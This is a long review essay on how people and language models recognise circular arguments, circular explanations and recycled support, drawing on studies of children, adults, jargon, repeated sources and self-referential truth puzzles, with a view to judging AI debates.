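Circular arguments may also be harder to recognise than the average fallacy. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* includes circularity among its types of fallacy and explains that circular arguments can seem cogent because they are deductively valid. Its example is the argument that controllers in most companies increasingly act as advisers to management on processes and as initiators of change, and therefore increasingly take on a consulting role for management in complex matters. This is equivalence circularity, like Whately's argument about free speech, but the professional vocabulary makes the second half sound like a consequence of the first. A reader has to work out that advising managers and consulting for them are the same activity.

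### Plausible premises

In a 2004 study by Neuman, Weinstock and their colleagues, which Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri review, people judged how plausible the statements were even when told to evaluate how the reason related to the claim. Similarly, Shaw found in 1996 that people who had to produce counterarguments tended to question whether a premise was true and seldom asked how well it supported the conclusion. They did better when Shaw asked them to rate the believability of the premises and the strength of the argument separately.

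These studies are about fallacies and arguments in general, but the habit they describe is particularly unhelpful against circular arguments. A judge who looks only at whether each statement is believable will miss the fault, which lies in the relation between premise and conclusion. With equivalence circularity, the premise is exactly as believable as the conclusion. Someone who already thinks the bridge is safe will accept every statement in "it's safe because it poses no danger", and someone who thinks it unsafe will reject the argument because they think the premise is false. Neither has noticed the circularity, but an experiment that recorded only whether people rejected the argument would count the second person as having resisted it.

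A larger experiment shows how strongly prior opinions affect such ratings. In *On being drawn to different types of arguments*, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen had 249 people judge strong and weak arguments for conclusions they believed or disbelieved. Participants made more errors when a strong argument supported something they disbelieved or a weak one supported something they believed. The experiment did not single out circular arguments. A study that does should include both conclusions that the judges believe and conclusions that they don't, or compare a circular argument with a non-circular one for the same conclusion.

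According to research that Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri summarise, people consider fallacies acceptable in a quarrel but not in an attempt to convince someone. People also recognise fallacies better when they engage in dialogue, are told to consider the opposite side, or are familiar with the fallacies. Debate should provide some of these benefits, because each debater's opponent presents the opposite side to the judge. But judges who see the debate as a quarrel may tolerate fallacies that they would reject in an honest discussion.

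### Assuming the answer in an outbreak

Some researchers think that people are right to accept certain circular arguments. Cummings (2014), in *Circles and Analogies in Public Health Reasoning*, argues that such arguments can serve as heuristics, quick rules of thumb that help people make judgements when they lack knowledge. Cummings starts with BSE, or mad cow disease, which scientists knew very little about when it appeared in British cattle. Cummings holds that a committee advising on research took for granted some of what it was trying to establish, and that this let its inquiry advance until independent evidence arrived. Cummings argues that when hardly anything is established yet, it makes no sense to insist that premises be better established than the conclusion.

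To find out whether the public agrees, Cummings sent a questionnaire about public-health stories to people aged 18 to 65, and 879 took part. Four of the stories concerned circular reasoning. In one, an unknown illness breaks out in the Congo, and scientists tentatively attribute it to a family of viruses. An emergency team can't obtain case histories because most victims are dead or too ill to answer questions. The team assumes the virus is the cause and tests patients' blood for its protein markers. Each respondent rated the strategy and then explained the rating.

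| What happened in the story | Valid | Moderately valid | Not valid at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inquiry succeeded | 57.9% | 29.8% | 12.3% |
| No independent evidence was available | 28.6% | 43.5% | 27.9% |
| The inquiry failed | 31.1% | 25.6% | 43.3% |
| Ample evidence was available but the scientists ignored it | 10.6% | 29.5% | 59.9% |

People were much more forgiving when the scientists had no other evidence than when they had other evidence but ignored it. In the first case, 72% thought the strategy at least moderately valid, compared with 40% in the second. Cummings also reports significance tests, but the percentages are a better guide because he misreads the tests, comparing the test statistic with 0.05, which is a threshold for the p-value derived from it. Education made little difference in the most obvious case, where the scientists ignored ample evidence. Among respondents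 with a university education, 60.5% rejected this strategy, compared with 58.8% of those with a secondary education.

Respondents who objected said that the scientists had overlooked evidence or had not considered other causes. This fits Rips's finding that people take grounding into account when they judge whether an argument is reasonable. Respondents also seem to have judged the strategy by its results. More than half called it valid when the inquiry succeeded and fewer than a third when it failed, although scientists choosing a strategy do not know how it will turn out. This comparison is only suggestive, because each row of the table comes from a story about a different disease or hazard, and the stories may have differed in other ways that mattered.

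The Congo story probably does not contain a circular argument. The team assumes that the virus is the cause to choose a test, and the test can prove that assumption wrong. The team would have a reason to drop the assumption if the blood contained no markers, and any markers it did contain would be evidence that doesn't rely on the assumption. Some respondents defended the strategy this way, saying that one has to assume something to test it. The reasoning would become circular if the team announced that the virus was the cause and gave its own assumption as the reason.

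So the heuristics claim is strongest where the reasoning is least circular. A working assumption can usefully give scientists somewhere to start while people are dying, but believing it more firmly because one started from it is a mistake under any of the standards discussed so far. Cummings also tentatively concludes that members of the public can use circular arguments to bridge gaps in their knowledge. However, the respondents were rating what scientists did. They did not have to construct an argument or decide what had caused the illness.

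This leniency could help a debater who is defending a false answer. The debater can always claim that no better evidence exists and that everyone has to start somewhere. If judges are as lenient as Cummings's respondents, they will give a circular argument some credit because of this excuse. Unless the opponent produces the missing evidence, the judge may have no way to tell that it exists.

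## How people rate explanations that only restate the question

There is more direct evidence about circular explanations than about circular arguments. A circular explanation, like the one about melatonin's sleep-inducing powers, concerns something the listener already accepts. Researchers therefore usually ask people how well the explanation answers the question or how satisfying it is, and less often whether they believe it.

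### One answer or two

Mills, Danovitch and colleagues (2017), in *Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, tested whether children can recognise a circular answer without a better one to compare it with. In the first of two studies, 53 children aged 6, 8 and 10 heard questions about eight animals that few children know, such as why pangolins climb trees. The circular answer was "Pangolins climb trees because there are trees around for them to climb", and the non-circular one was that they eat insects that live in trees.

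Each child first heard eight answers one at a time and rated each on a five-point scale, from two thumbs down to two thumbs up. The child then heard both kinds of answer to eight other questions about the same animals and picked the better one in each pair. The table gives the share of children who told the two kinds apart.

| Age | Rated single circular answers lower on average | Chose the non-circular answer in most pairs |
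|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55% | 70% |
| 8 | 94% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

When shown pairs of answers, every age group chose the non-circular one more often than chance. The 6-year-olds did much less well with single answers. Only 55% of them gave the circular answers a lower average rating, and about half would have done so by rating at random. Comparing answers seems to have helped them, although some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the pairs always came second. Mills and colleagues chose this order so that the pairs would not influence how children rated the single answers.

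A child can rate non-circular answers above circular ones and still think the circular ones are fairly good. The midpoint of the scale, a sideways thumb, stood for an answer that gives some helpful information. Only the 10-year-olds rated circular answers below the midpoint on average, and the statistical evidence for that was weak. The second study used "how" questions, 87 new children and a scale of circles with varying amounts of green ink. All three age groups rated the non-circular answers higher, but none rated the circular ones below the midpoint.

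The children were willing to give low ratings. They rated nonsensical answers, and true statements about an animal that had nothing to do with the question, lower than circular answers, although circular answers don't explain anything either. Mills and colleagues suggest that children sometimes fail to notice that a circular answer adds nothing because they have to keep the question in mind while they think about the answer. An irrelevant answer is probably easier to spot because it changes the subject.

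The pangolin answer may also deserve a little credit because it does not quite restate the question, since there must be trees before an animal can climb them. A child who gave it a sideways thumb was being generous but may have understood it fully.

At the end of each study, the children could take home as many fact cards about the animals as they liked. In the second study, those who rated circular answers lower took somewhat more cards (a correlation of −0.24), and verbal intelligence did not fully explain this. In the first study, the link appeared only among the 8- and 10-year-olds. But the children were equally interested in the animals they had heard good explanations about and in the others. Children who recognise empty answers seem to be more curious in general, but there is no sign yet that they look for the particular information that was missing.

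### The answer and the person giving it

Earlier work had found that the ability to spot circular explanations develops during primary school. In a 2008 study by Baum, Danovitch and Keil, children aged 5 to 10 compared circular and non-circular explanations of natural phenomena, such as why polar bears are white. The youngest had only a fragile preference for the non-circular explanations, while the 10-year-olds had a strong one.

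Corriveau and Kurkul (2014), in *Why Does Rain Fall?*, found signs that even 3-year-olds can favor non-circular explanations when the explanations are short. One circular explanation said that it rains "because water falls from the sky and gets us wet". The alternative said that the clouds fill with water and get too heavy. With explanations averaging 27 words, 3-year-olds chose the non-circular one in 2.2 of 4 trials, which is close to guessing, and 5-year-olds did so in 3.5. When the researchers cut the explanations to fewer than 13 words, a new group of 3-year-olds did so in 2.6. This fits the idea that memory is part of the problem, but each group had only 16 or 17 children, so the difference of 0.4 could easily be chance.

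The same two speakers then explained some unfamiliar objects, this time giving equally good reasons. Children of both ages tended to believe the speaker who had avoided circular explanations earlier. This was much more common among children who had noticed the difference at the start. Of the 40 who had chosen at least three of the four non-circular explanations, 58% sided with that speaker on at least six of eight later questions, compared with 16% of the other 25. A circular explanation can therefore damage a speaker's credibility on other subjects. The 3-year-olds tended to believe the non-circular speaker even though they couldn't say which speaker had explained things better.

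Trust can also affect how people judge an explanation. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, ran two experiments with 310 children aged 4 to 6. Each child chose between answers to science questions from a familiar voice assistant (Alexa, Siri or Google) and from either another child or a teacher. The assistant gave all the circular answers for about half the children and all the non-circular ones for the rest. An experimenter read everything aloud, so the children were reacting to the source's name and picture, not its voice.

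Most children preferred the assistant's answers to those of either human. Asked afterwards whether the assistant had been good at explaining, most said yes, even if all its answers had been circular. Most also said the teacher had been good at explaining if her answers had been non-circular, but they were about evenly divided if her answers had been circular.

The experiment with the teacher does not fully support Haber and colleagues' conclusion that children seem to ignore the quality of explanations from voice assistants. Children sided with the assistant more often when its answers were non-circular, and the group as a whole rated it better than the teacher only in that condition. When the assistant gave circular answers and the teacher gave informative ones, the children were evenly divided about which was better. Quality therefore affected their judgement, but the assistant's reputation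 was enough to make up for the lack of content in its circular answers. Haber and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity may have contributed, because each child knew the device but saw the teacher only as a picture.

### Empty reasons and impressive words

Adults can accept an empty reason. In the best-known experiment, by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to the bare request and 93% agreed when the experimenter added "because I have to make copies". That reason is empty, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, but it worked about as well as saying "I'm in a rush" (94%). With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or no reason, and 42% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush.

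Langer and her colleagues took this to mean that when little is at stake, people respond to the form of a request without thinking about it. Folkes (1985) disputed this after a partial replication in which the content of the reason affected people's agreement even to small favours. Langer's experiment also measured politeness more than belief. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites it as evidence that people prefer longer explanations, but people may let a stranger use the photocopier without finding the explanation good.

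Aslanov and Guerra (2024), in *Tautological formal explanations are satisfactory regardless of prior knowledge*, tested explanations whose circularity is harder to notice. One explicitly circular explanation was that an atom has an electric charge "because it is an electrically charged atom". A disguised version was "because it is an ion", which adds nothing for anyone who knows that an ion is by definition an electrically charged atom or molecule. A proper explanation was that the atom has more electrons than protons.

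In Aslanov and Guerra's first experiment, Chilean students rated explanations from 1 to 7. Disguised restatements of the question scored about 0.6 points higher than explicit ones and 0.6 points lower than proper explanations. Just before each rating, the students picked a definition of the relevant term from three options. Aslanov and Guerra report that picking the right definition made no difference, but they also calculated that the experiment had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a difference, so we can conclude very little from this result.

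In the second experiment, the correct definition appeared on the same screen as the disguised explanation, but students still rated that explanation about one point higher than the explicit version. This is more striking because they could see that "ion" meant what the question had already told them. However, the definitions appeared only with the disguised explanations, so some students may have given credit for the helpful definition rather than the explanation.

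The researchers also excluded anyone who gave the top rating to 14 or more explanations, which removed 12 of the 58 people in the first experiment. They suspected that these people weren't paying attention, but some of them may have been easy to satisfy, and those are the people of most interest here.

### Brains and jargon

In a series of experiments, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings, each with and without irrelevant neuroscience. The bad explanations merely repeated the results in other words, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, and *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* calls them circular. The experiments therefore show how people rate circular explanations, though most discussions of them focus on the neuroscience. Non-experts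 found explanations more satisfying when they mentioned neuroscience, and the effect was larger for the bad ones. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar preference in other sciences, where people liked irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation about biology.

Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate the neuroscience effect, along with a related effect of brain images, had largely failed. In their own experiments, people found neuroscience persuasive when it supported what they already believed and criticised the same study when it did not. The study they described to participants was not circular, so this finding is about evidence in general.

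More recent experiments give stronger evidence that technical language helps circular explanations in particular. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The plain circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. A second version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third replaced the plain words with terms like these, keeping the length the same. Separate groups rated explanations that gave part of the mechanism, or all of its main steps, in the same three versions.

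These are the approximate average ratings for satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | Plain | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Part of the mechanism | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| All the main steps | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Jargon raised ratings only for the circular explanations. Adding it to the better explanations made no reliable difference, and replacing their plain words with it lowered their ratings. Even with jargon, a circular explanation scored below the midpoint of 4 and below a plain explanation that gave part of the mechanism. Different people rated each row, so comparisons between rows are only rough, but these adults seem to have recognised that the circular explanations were poor, with or without jargon.

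Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice a gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. In later experiments, participants reported fewer gaps when a circular explanation contained jargon, and this accounted statistically for much of jargon's effect on satisfaction. Participants did not need to understand the jargon, since replacing "hydrolysis" with the invented word "dryholysis" still made an explanation more satisfying than leaving the term out. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but this cannot fully explain the effect, because jargon did the same for complete explanations without making them more satisfying.

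Some of the jargon did add information. One circular explanation of why food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gases was that the waste undergoes chemical transformations that produce them. The technical version named two of these transformations, hydrolysis and acidogenesis. A chemist could learn something from the names, and a layperson might reasonably assume that they refer to a process chemists understand. Cruz and Lombrozo accept that the higher ratings need not be irrational. How much credit such words deserve depends on how often the people who use them know what they are talking about, and a reader who has never seen the word "dryholysis" cannot tell that it is made up.

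### When comparison fails, and what else helps

The pangolin experiment suggests that putting a better explanation beside an empty one helps people recognize the empty one, but technical language can undermine this. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues asked people to compare good and bad explanations directly. People usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In the children's experiments, Mills and colleagues matched the two answers for length and reading difficulty, so the circular one had no such advantage.

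Cruz and Lombrozo tried two other remedies, each of which removed about half the advantage of jargon. The first was a follow-up question that people could answer correctly only with details found in the complete explanation but not in the circular one. Attempting the question cut the advantage from about 1.0 point to 0.5. The second was to have people write their own explanation of the phenomenon, which cut it from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Both tasks made readers try to use what they thought they had learned, which can show them how little they had learned.

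Before the writing task, people who had read jargon were more confident that they could explain the phenomenon than people who had read the plain version. In a subset of the data that the researchers examined closely, 78% of the explanations people wrote after reading jargon contained none of it. A new group of readers rated explanations that kept the jargon higher than those based on the plain version, but did not clearly favor those that had dropped it.

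### Explaining a fact and proving it

An explanation can fail without giving any reason to doubt the fact it was meant to explain. Saying that pangolins climb trees because there are trees to climb doesn't explain why they climb, but it doesn't make it less believable that they do. A person's rating of that explanation, whether low or high, therefore does not show whether a circular argument for a disputed claim would convince them.

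The distinction is less clear when the listener knows nothing about the subject. Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to rate explanations of why scented candles cause bladder cancer. Many of the raters had probably never heard this claim, so the question and the explanation were their only evidence for it. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* points out that people often depend on others to explain things they know little about, and then have to judge both how convincing the explanation is and how far to trust its source. A satisfying explanation might therefore also make the supposed fact more believable, but satisfaction ratings alone can't show whether it does.

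A few experiments avoid this problem by using a disputed fact, which makes them tests of circular arguments. In *Early sensitivity to arguments*, Mercier, Bernard and Clément (2014) told children aged 3 to 5 and a group of adults about a girl looking for her dog. Two characters pointed in different directions. One said the dog went this way "because I've seen him go in this direction", and the other said it went this way "because he went in this direction". Every age group more often believed the character who said they had seen the dog.

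This result is limited evidence that children notice circularity, because an eyewitness account is good evidence and a child could choose it without noticing anything wrong with the other argument. The second task was a better test because it compared a circular argument about a cat's location with a speaker who just stated where the cat had gone. By the Bayesian standard, the two deserve equal weight, because repeating the claim adds no evidence. The 3-year-olds and the adults did not favour either speaker, but the 4- and 5-year-olds favoured the circular argument. Mercier and colleagues suggest that older children may take such an argument as a sign of dominance, as if the speaker had said "because I say so".

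Jarrett (2014), *Three-year-olds show greater suspicion of circular arguments than adults*, draws a bolder conclusion from the first task. A minority of adults and older children chose the circular argument every time, and none of the 3-year-olds did. But most adults preferred the eyewitness, and in the second task adults as a group gave the circular argument no extra credit, as the standard requires. The title is therefore rather unfair to adults.

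The results with the dog have been replicated elsewhere. *Japanese preschoolers' evaluation of circular and non-circular arguments* (Mercier, Sudo and colleagues, 2017) found that 32 of 41 Japanese 5-year-olds believed the eyewitness, as did 24 of 25 university students who heard the same wording. In an earlier version, children chose the eyewitness only 62% of the time. The researchers thought a Japanese particle that expresses certainty might have made the two arguments in that version seem more alike, so they removed it. But they also stopped repeating the story, since the repetition had puzzled the children, and the improvement may have had nothing to do with the particle.

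Two studies bear on whether dominant speakers can get away with circular arguments, as they might if such arguments gain force by sounding dominant. *The influence of power and reason on young Maya children's endorsement* (Castelain, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) tested children aged 4 to 6 in a traditional Maya community. Without arguments, the children believed a dominant speaker over a subordinate one, but they sided with the subordinate when the subordinate gave a strong argument and the dominant speaker a weak one. Ma, Cui and Wan similarly found that Chinese and American children preferred non-circular explanations even when they came from the subordinate speaker. When the children later had to choose whom to learn something new from, they preferred neither speaker, which suggests that the dominant speaker's rank and poor explanations roughly cancelled out.

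In these contests the other speaker had a good reason, and only the cat task shows what adults do when neither side has any evidence. Adults did well on it, but the claim and its repetition were in one short sentence and used the same everyday words. In a debate the repetition may come several turns later and in technical terms, so the judge will have to remember the original claim to recognise it.

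## How people count repeated and recycled support

A long circular argument can sound like several separate reasons. A judge who doesn't trace how the steps of the footbridge argument fit together may count the engineer's one report three times and arrive at a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.43.

Psychologists and economists have studied several mistakes that could lead a judge to accept a circular argument. None of the experiments below presented anyone with such an argument, so they show how one could persuade people but not whether it does.

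### Four articles, one expert

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) asked 240 people to read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic article, each citing a different expert. Another group read the same mix, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A baseline group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

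The researchers ran five such experiments, with 240 new people each time. The table shows how many points higher agreement was than in the baseline group.

| What people read | Four sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| The economic news, with a question about its sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
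| The economic news, counting only people who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first four rows, one source cited four times was nearly as persuasive as four sources. People noticed the repetition. They were good at picking out the names they had seen, and in the first experiment the result was the same among those who identified every source correctly. The essays were attributed to students who lacked the expertise to check the claims, and every essay in favour of the tax contained the same six facts.

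For the fourth row, the researchers first asked people which would be more believable, articles that each cite their own source or articles that share one. Half chose separate sources, but even they gave the shared source most of the credit they gave separate ones. The six-point gap was not statistically reliable, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest discount. People gave shared sources less credit in all four rows, so they may discount them slightly.

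Giving a shared source some extra credit can be reasonable. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge that readers might think the students all chose the same source because it was the most persuasive. Four economists may also be less independent than they seem, since they could all be using the same government statistics. Neither reason applies well to the bear sighting. If one student says she saw the bear, three more articles quoting her add almost nothing, and people treated them that way. People can discount recycled testimony when its origin is obvious.

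Later studies support this. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people gave independent sources more weight only when the materials strongly emphasised their independence. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes the remedy as telling people how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 78 American adults social media posts about 60 real claims. Independent sources had a small advantage on average, but only 23% of participants consistently preferred them.

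Connor Desai and colleagues also tested whether people eventually notice the repetition. Participants saw one post for and one against genetically modified crops, then nine more in favour, in three batches. The posts came from different news outlets and cited either a new expert each time or the same one. After the first batch, confidence had risen about equally in both groups. It then kept rising for people who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had much the same result.

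People did better here than the earlier experiments suggested, but they stopped adding credit for the repeated expert without taking back the credit they had already given. The researchers also excluded participants who misremembered which experts they had seen, so the result describes people who kept track of the sources.

Tracking sources may be harder in a circular argument, because each step names something different, whereas someone who checks four articles that rely on one expert can see the same name in each.

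### Counting a number too many times

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) used numerical estimates, whose proper weight is easier to determine exactly than that of a fourth article about Japan's economy. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more if they were accurate. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. Some participants saw all four estimates. The others saw A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one of the others. They knew how the averages worked and had to pass a quiz about them before starting. They could work out the original estimates from the averages, so both groups had the same information.

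In one task, the numbers were:

| Group | Numbers shown | Their average | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates | 12, 9, 10, 0 | 7.75 | 8 |
| Estimates mixed with A's | 12, 10.5, 11, 6 | 9.88 | 9.1 |

The best answer for both groups is 7.75. Someone who averages the second row counts A's 12 once in full and three times at half weight, which gives it 62.5% of the total weight instead of 25%. The median answer of 9.1 is a little under two-thirds of the way from the correct answer to that average. Answers differed in the expected direction in nine of the ten tasks.

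Enke and Zimmermann also scored each participant's error, from 0 for someone who fully corrected for the overlap to 1 for someone who ignored it. The median was 0.68 in the group with mixed estimates and 0.05 in the group with independent ones. But participants tended to score near 0 or 1, so the median describes few of them. Most either worked back to the original estimates or took the averages at face value. If debate judges are similar, some will recognize recycled support and others will miss it completely.

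Offering three times as much money made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the error. Feedback did not reduce it either in a related experiment where people traded assets. Feedback can even mislead people, because a mistaken answer is sometimes closer to the truth by luck, as in the task above, where the container held 10 items.

When Enke and Zimmermann reduced the number of messages, using two computers and a single average, the error disappeared. In that version, however, the average was itself the correct answer, so participants could just copy it. Enke and Zimmermann then kept the two computers but sent participants four messages that combined the computers' estimates in different ways. The error returned, even though the correct answer was still there to copy. The difficulty therefore lay mainly in noticing the overlap rather than in doing the arithmetic.

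Drawing attention to the overlap helped too. Other participants alternated between tasks with independent estimates and tasks with mixed ones, with instructions to watch which kind they had. This roughly halved the average error. A hint to think carefully about what the averages implied had a similar effect.

This suggests that in a debate, a circular argument spread over many turns would be more dangerous than a short one, and that an opponent could help by pointing out where the support comes from. However, A's estimate was real evidence, even though people gave it too much weight, and a purely circular argument contains no evidence. Judges might notice that more easily, or they might still give the argument weight it doesn't deserve.

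### Repetition and belief

People also tend to believe a statement more when they have seen or heard it before, even if nobody has given a reason for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones.

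That effect is small and varied considerably between studies, depending partly on the type of statement, what people had to do when they first saw it, and whether there were signs that it was true or false. A debate judge, who is looking for reasons to doubt each side, may respond differently from someone reading a list of trivia.

The effect of repetition on belief also seems to have a limit. Connor Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw trivia statements up to 16 times over two weeks. Most of the increase in belief came within the first five to ten exposures. Other researchers they cite found that heavy repetition can make people suspect that someone is trying to persuade them instead of informing them.

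Rips found that people rate an argument as less reasonable when it repeats an earlier claim. This can be consistent with the illusory truth effect, because his participants could see the repetition in the argument they were evaluating. A judge could mark a debater down for repeating "the bridge is safe" and still find the claim more familiar and easier to believe. A debater who rewords the claim to hide the repetition might benefit just as much, since the research that Connor Desai and colleagues review suggests that reworded claims gain about as much belief as exact repetitions.

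### When the verdict changes the evidence

So far the repetition has come from the materials, but judges can also create circular support themselves. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave students an invented lawsuit. A software company, Quest, sued an investor, Smith, claiming that his negative message on an internet bulletin board had ruined the company. The two sides disagreed about six points, including whether the message was well founded, what Smith's motive was, and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which cannot.

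Before reading about the case, students rated similar claims in unrelated settings. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −5, favouring Smith, to 5, favouring Quest. Students who later decided for Quest initially averaged 0.37, and those who later decided for Smith averaged −0.20. After giving their verdicts, the two groups averaged 1.42 and −1.56. Although the students split 26 to 22, three-quarters of them chose one of the two highest confidence levels.

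This alone does not show that the verdict influenced the ratings, since students who came to find Quest's arguments stronger would decide for Quest. The connections that formed among the six points are stronger evidence. At first, students' opinions on one point barely predicted their opinions on another, and only two of the 21 correlations among the points and the verdict were reliably positive. Afterwards, 20 were. For example, students who thought Smith was vindictive had become more likely to also think that the internet resembled a newspaper.

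Some students rated the arguments before giving a final verdict, while they believed they were waiting to hear another judge's decision. Their ratings had already shifted. Holyoak and Simon take this as evidence that the shift helps people reach a decision and is not just a justification after the fact. But the students had just said which way they were leaning, so they could have been justifying that leaning.

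In a later experiment, half of the students read that Smith had a history of honest criticism, and the other half read that he had a history of harming companies. Only 28% of the first group decided for Quest, compared with 78% of the second. The information also affected whether students thought the message was well founded and whether they thought it had caused Quest's collapse. But if Smith had attacked companies unfairly before, that is some reason to doubt his latest attack. His character should not matter to the comparison with newspapers, and there the difference was in the expected direction but could have been due to chance.

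*Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning* (Read, Snow and Simon, 2003) reports a similar shift among 334 people who judged a murder case. People who convicted the defendant became more favourable to the evidence against him, and those who acquitted him became less so. Their general beliefs also shifted, including their beliefs about whether witnesses are usually accurate when they identify someone they have seen once or twice before. A verdict in one invented case is no evidence about witnesses in general, yet believing that witnesses are usually accurate makes the identification look stronger, which in turn supports a conviction. General beliefs did not shift in a companion experiment about whether a couple would marry.

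*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) states the rule that such judges break: reasoning should run from premises to conclusions and not back again. It also argues that the process that leads people to break this rule usually serves them well, because it turns conflicting information into a usable decision. Taken literally, the rule is too strict. If a load test shows that the footbridge is safe, a judge should think somewhat better of the engineer who approved it. But the judge would be wrong to then treat her improved reputation as further evidence that the bridge is safe.

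A judge who leans towards the debater defending the bridge could make this mistake on their own. The leaning makes the engineer seem more reliable, which makes the bridge seem safer. If the debater then makes the same circular argument, the judge may find it natural because it matches their own reasoning. The lawsuit resembles a debate fairly closely, with opposing arguments on every point, but neither side's case contained a deliberately circular argument.

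### Testing a loop directly

An experiment could combine these methods with a real circular argument. Judges would receive the figures from the earlier footbridge calculation. Different groups would then read cases of equal length, padded with irrelevant details where necessary, and estimate the probability that a particular bridge is safe.

| Case | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| A loop with no report | 0.20 |
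| One engineer's report | 0.43 |
| The same report, with a loop built on it | 0.43 |
| The same report, which three speakers quote | 0.43 |
| Reports from two independent engineers | 0.69 |

If judges gave the report with the loop a probability near 0.69, they would be counting the loop as a second report. Comparing that probability with the one they give the report that three speakers quote would show whether a loop misleads people more or less than ordinary recycled testimony. The experimenters could also lengthen the loop or have an opponent point it out to half of the judges.

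At the end, judges would estimate how often engineers approve unsafe bridges. They already know the answer is 30%, so a lower estimate from those who had become convinced that the bridge was safe would suggest that their verdict had changed their view of the evidence. Judges would also say whether the argument was circular, so that the experimenters could measure whether they noticed the circularity separately from whether they discounted the argument.

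## How language models judge circular statements and reasoning steps

A language model may judge an AI debate, and two kinds of test show how such models handle circularity. In one, the model judges whether a set of statements that refer to one another can be consistent. In the other, it judges whether each step of a worked solution is acceptable. Models have tended to be too harsh in the first and too lenient in the second, although few of the items in either are circular arguments for a disputed claim.

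### Three speakers and one solution

"This sentence is false" cannot consistently be true or false. "This sentence is true" can be either. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, studied a third case, in which statements refer to one another in a circle but only one combination of truth values works. In the opening example, three speakers each make one statement:

- A says that B's statement is true.
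- B says that C's statement is false.
- C says that A's statement is false and B's is true.

To solve this by hand, first suppose that A's statement is true. Then B's is also true, so C's must be false. This is consistent, because C's statement says that A's is false. Now suppose that A's statement is false. Then B's is not true, so C's must be true. But C's statement says that B's is true, which is a contradiction. The only solution is that A's and B's statements are true and C's is false.

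The solution requires making an assumption and checking whether it holds. Someone who accepts only what they have already established cannot start, because A's truth depends on B's, B's on C's, and C's on both A's and B's. Bae compares this to solving x = 2x − 3 by repeatedly replacing x with 2x − 3. The substitution never ends, although x = 3 solves the equation.

Guessing and revising can fail too. If we start by calling all three statements false and then re-evaluate them all at once, only B's statement comes out true. The second round makes all three true, the third makes only A's true, and the fourth makes only B's true again, so the guesses repeat forever.

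### Three controls

Language models were already known to be unreliable on puzzles about who is telling the truth. But such puzzles always contain a circle, so a failure could mean that the circle confused the model or just that the puzzle was hard. Bae therefore compared each circular problem with versions that had the same solution. Applied to the three speakers, two of these versions look like this:

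| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Circular | A: "B is true." B: "C is false." C: "A is false and B is true." |
| Cycle cut | A: "TRUE." B: "TRUE." C: "A is false and B is true." |
| Constraints | "At least one of these holds: bit A is 0, bit B is 1", and six more conditions of this kind |

To break the cycle, Bae put the statements in a random order (here A, B, C) and replaced every reference to the same or a later statement with that statement's value in the solution. A and B are then true from the start, and C is found to be false one step later. The constraint version keeps the logic of the original but removes any mention of truth.

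The third control addressed unusual wording, since language models can do worse on text to which they assign low probability. Bae made more copies of each problem with the cycle cut, changing only the names of the statements, and measured the probability each model assigned to them. Bae then compared the circular problem with the copy closest to it in probability and length.

In the main test, Bae gave four open models 56 circular problems with four to six statements each. For each problem, the models were asked whether a particular statement was TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED (it could be either) or INCONSISTENT (no combination of truth values works). Each problem had exactly one solution, so INCONSISTENT was always wrong, a mistake Bae calls a phantom paradox.

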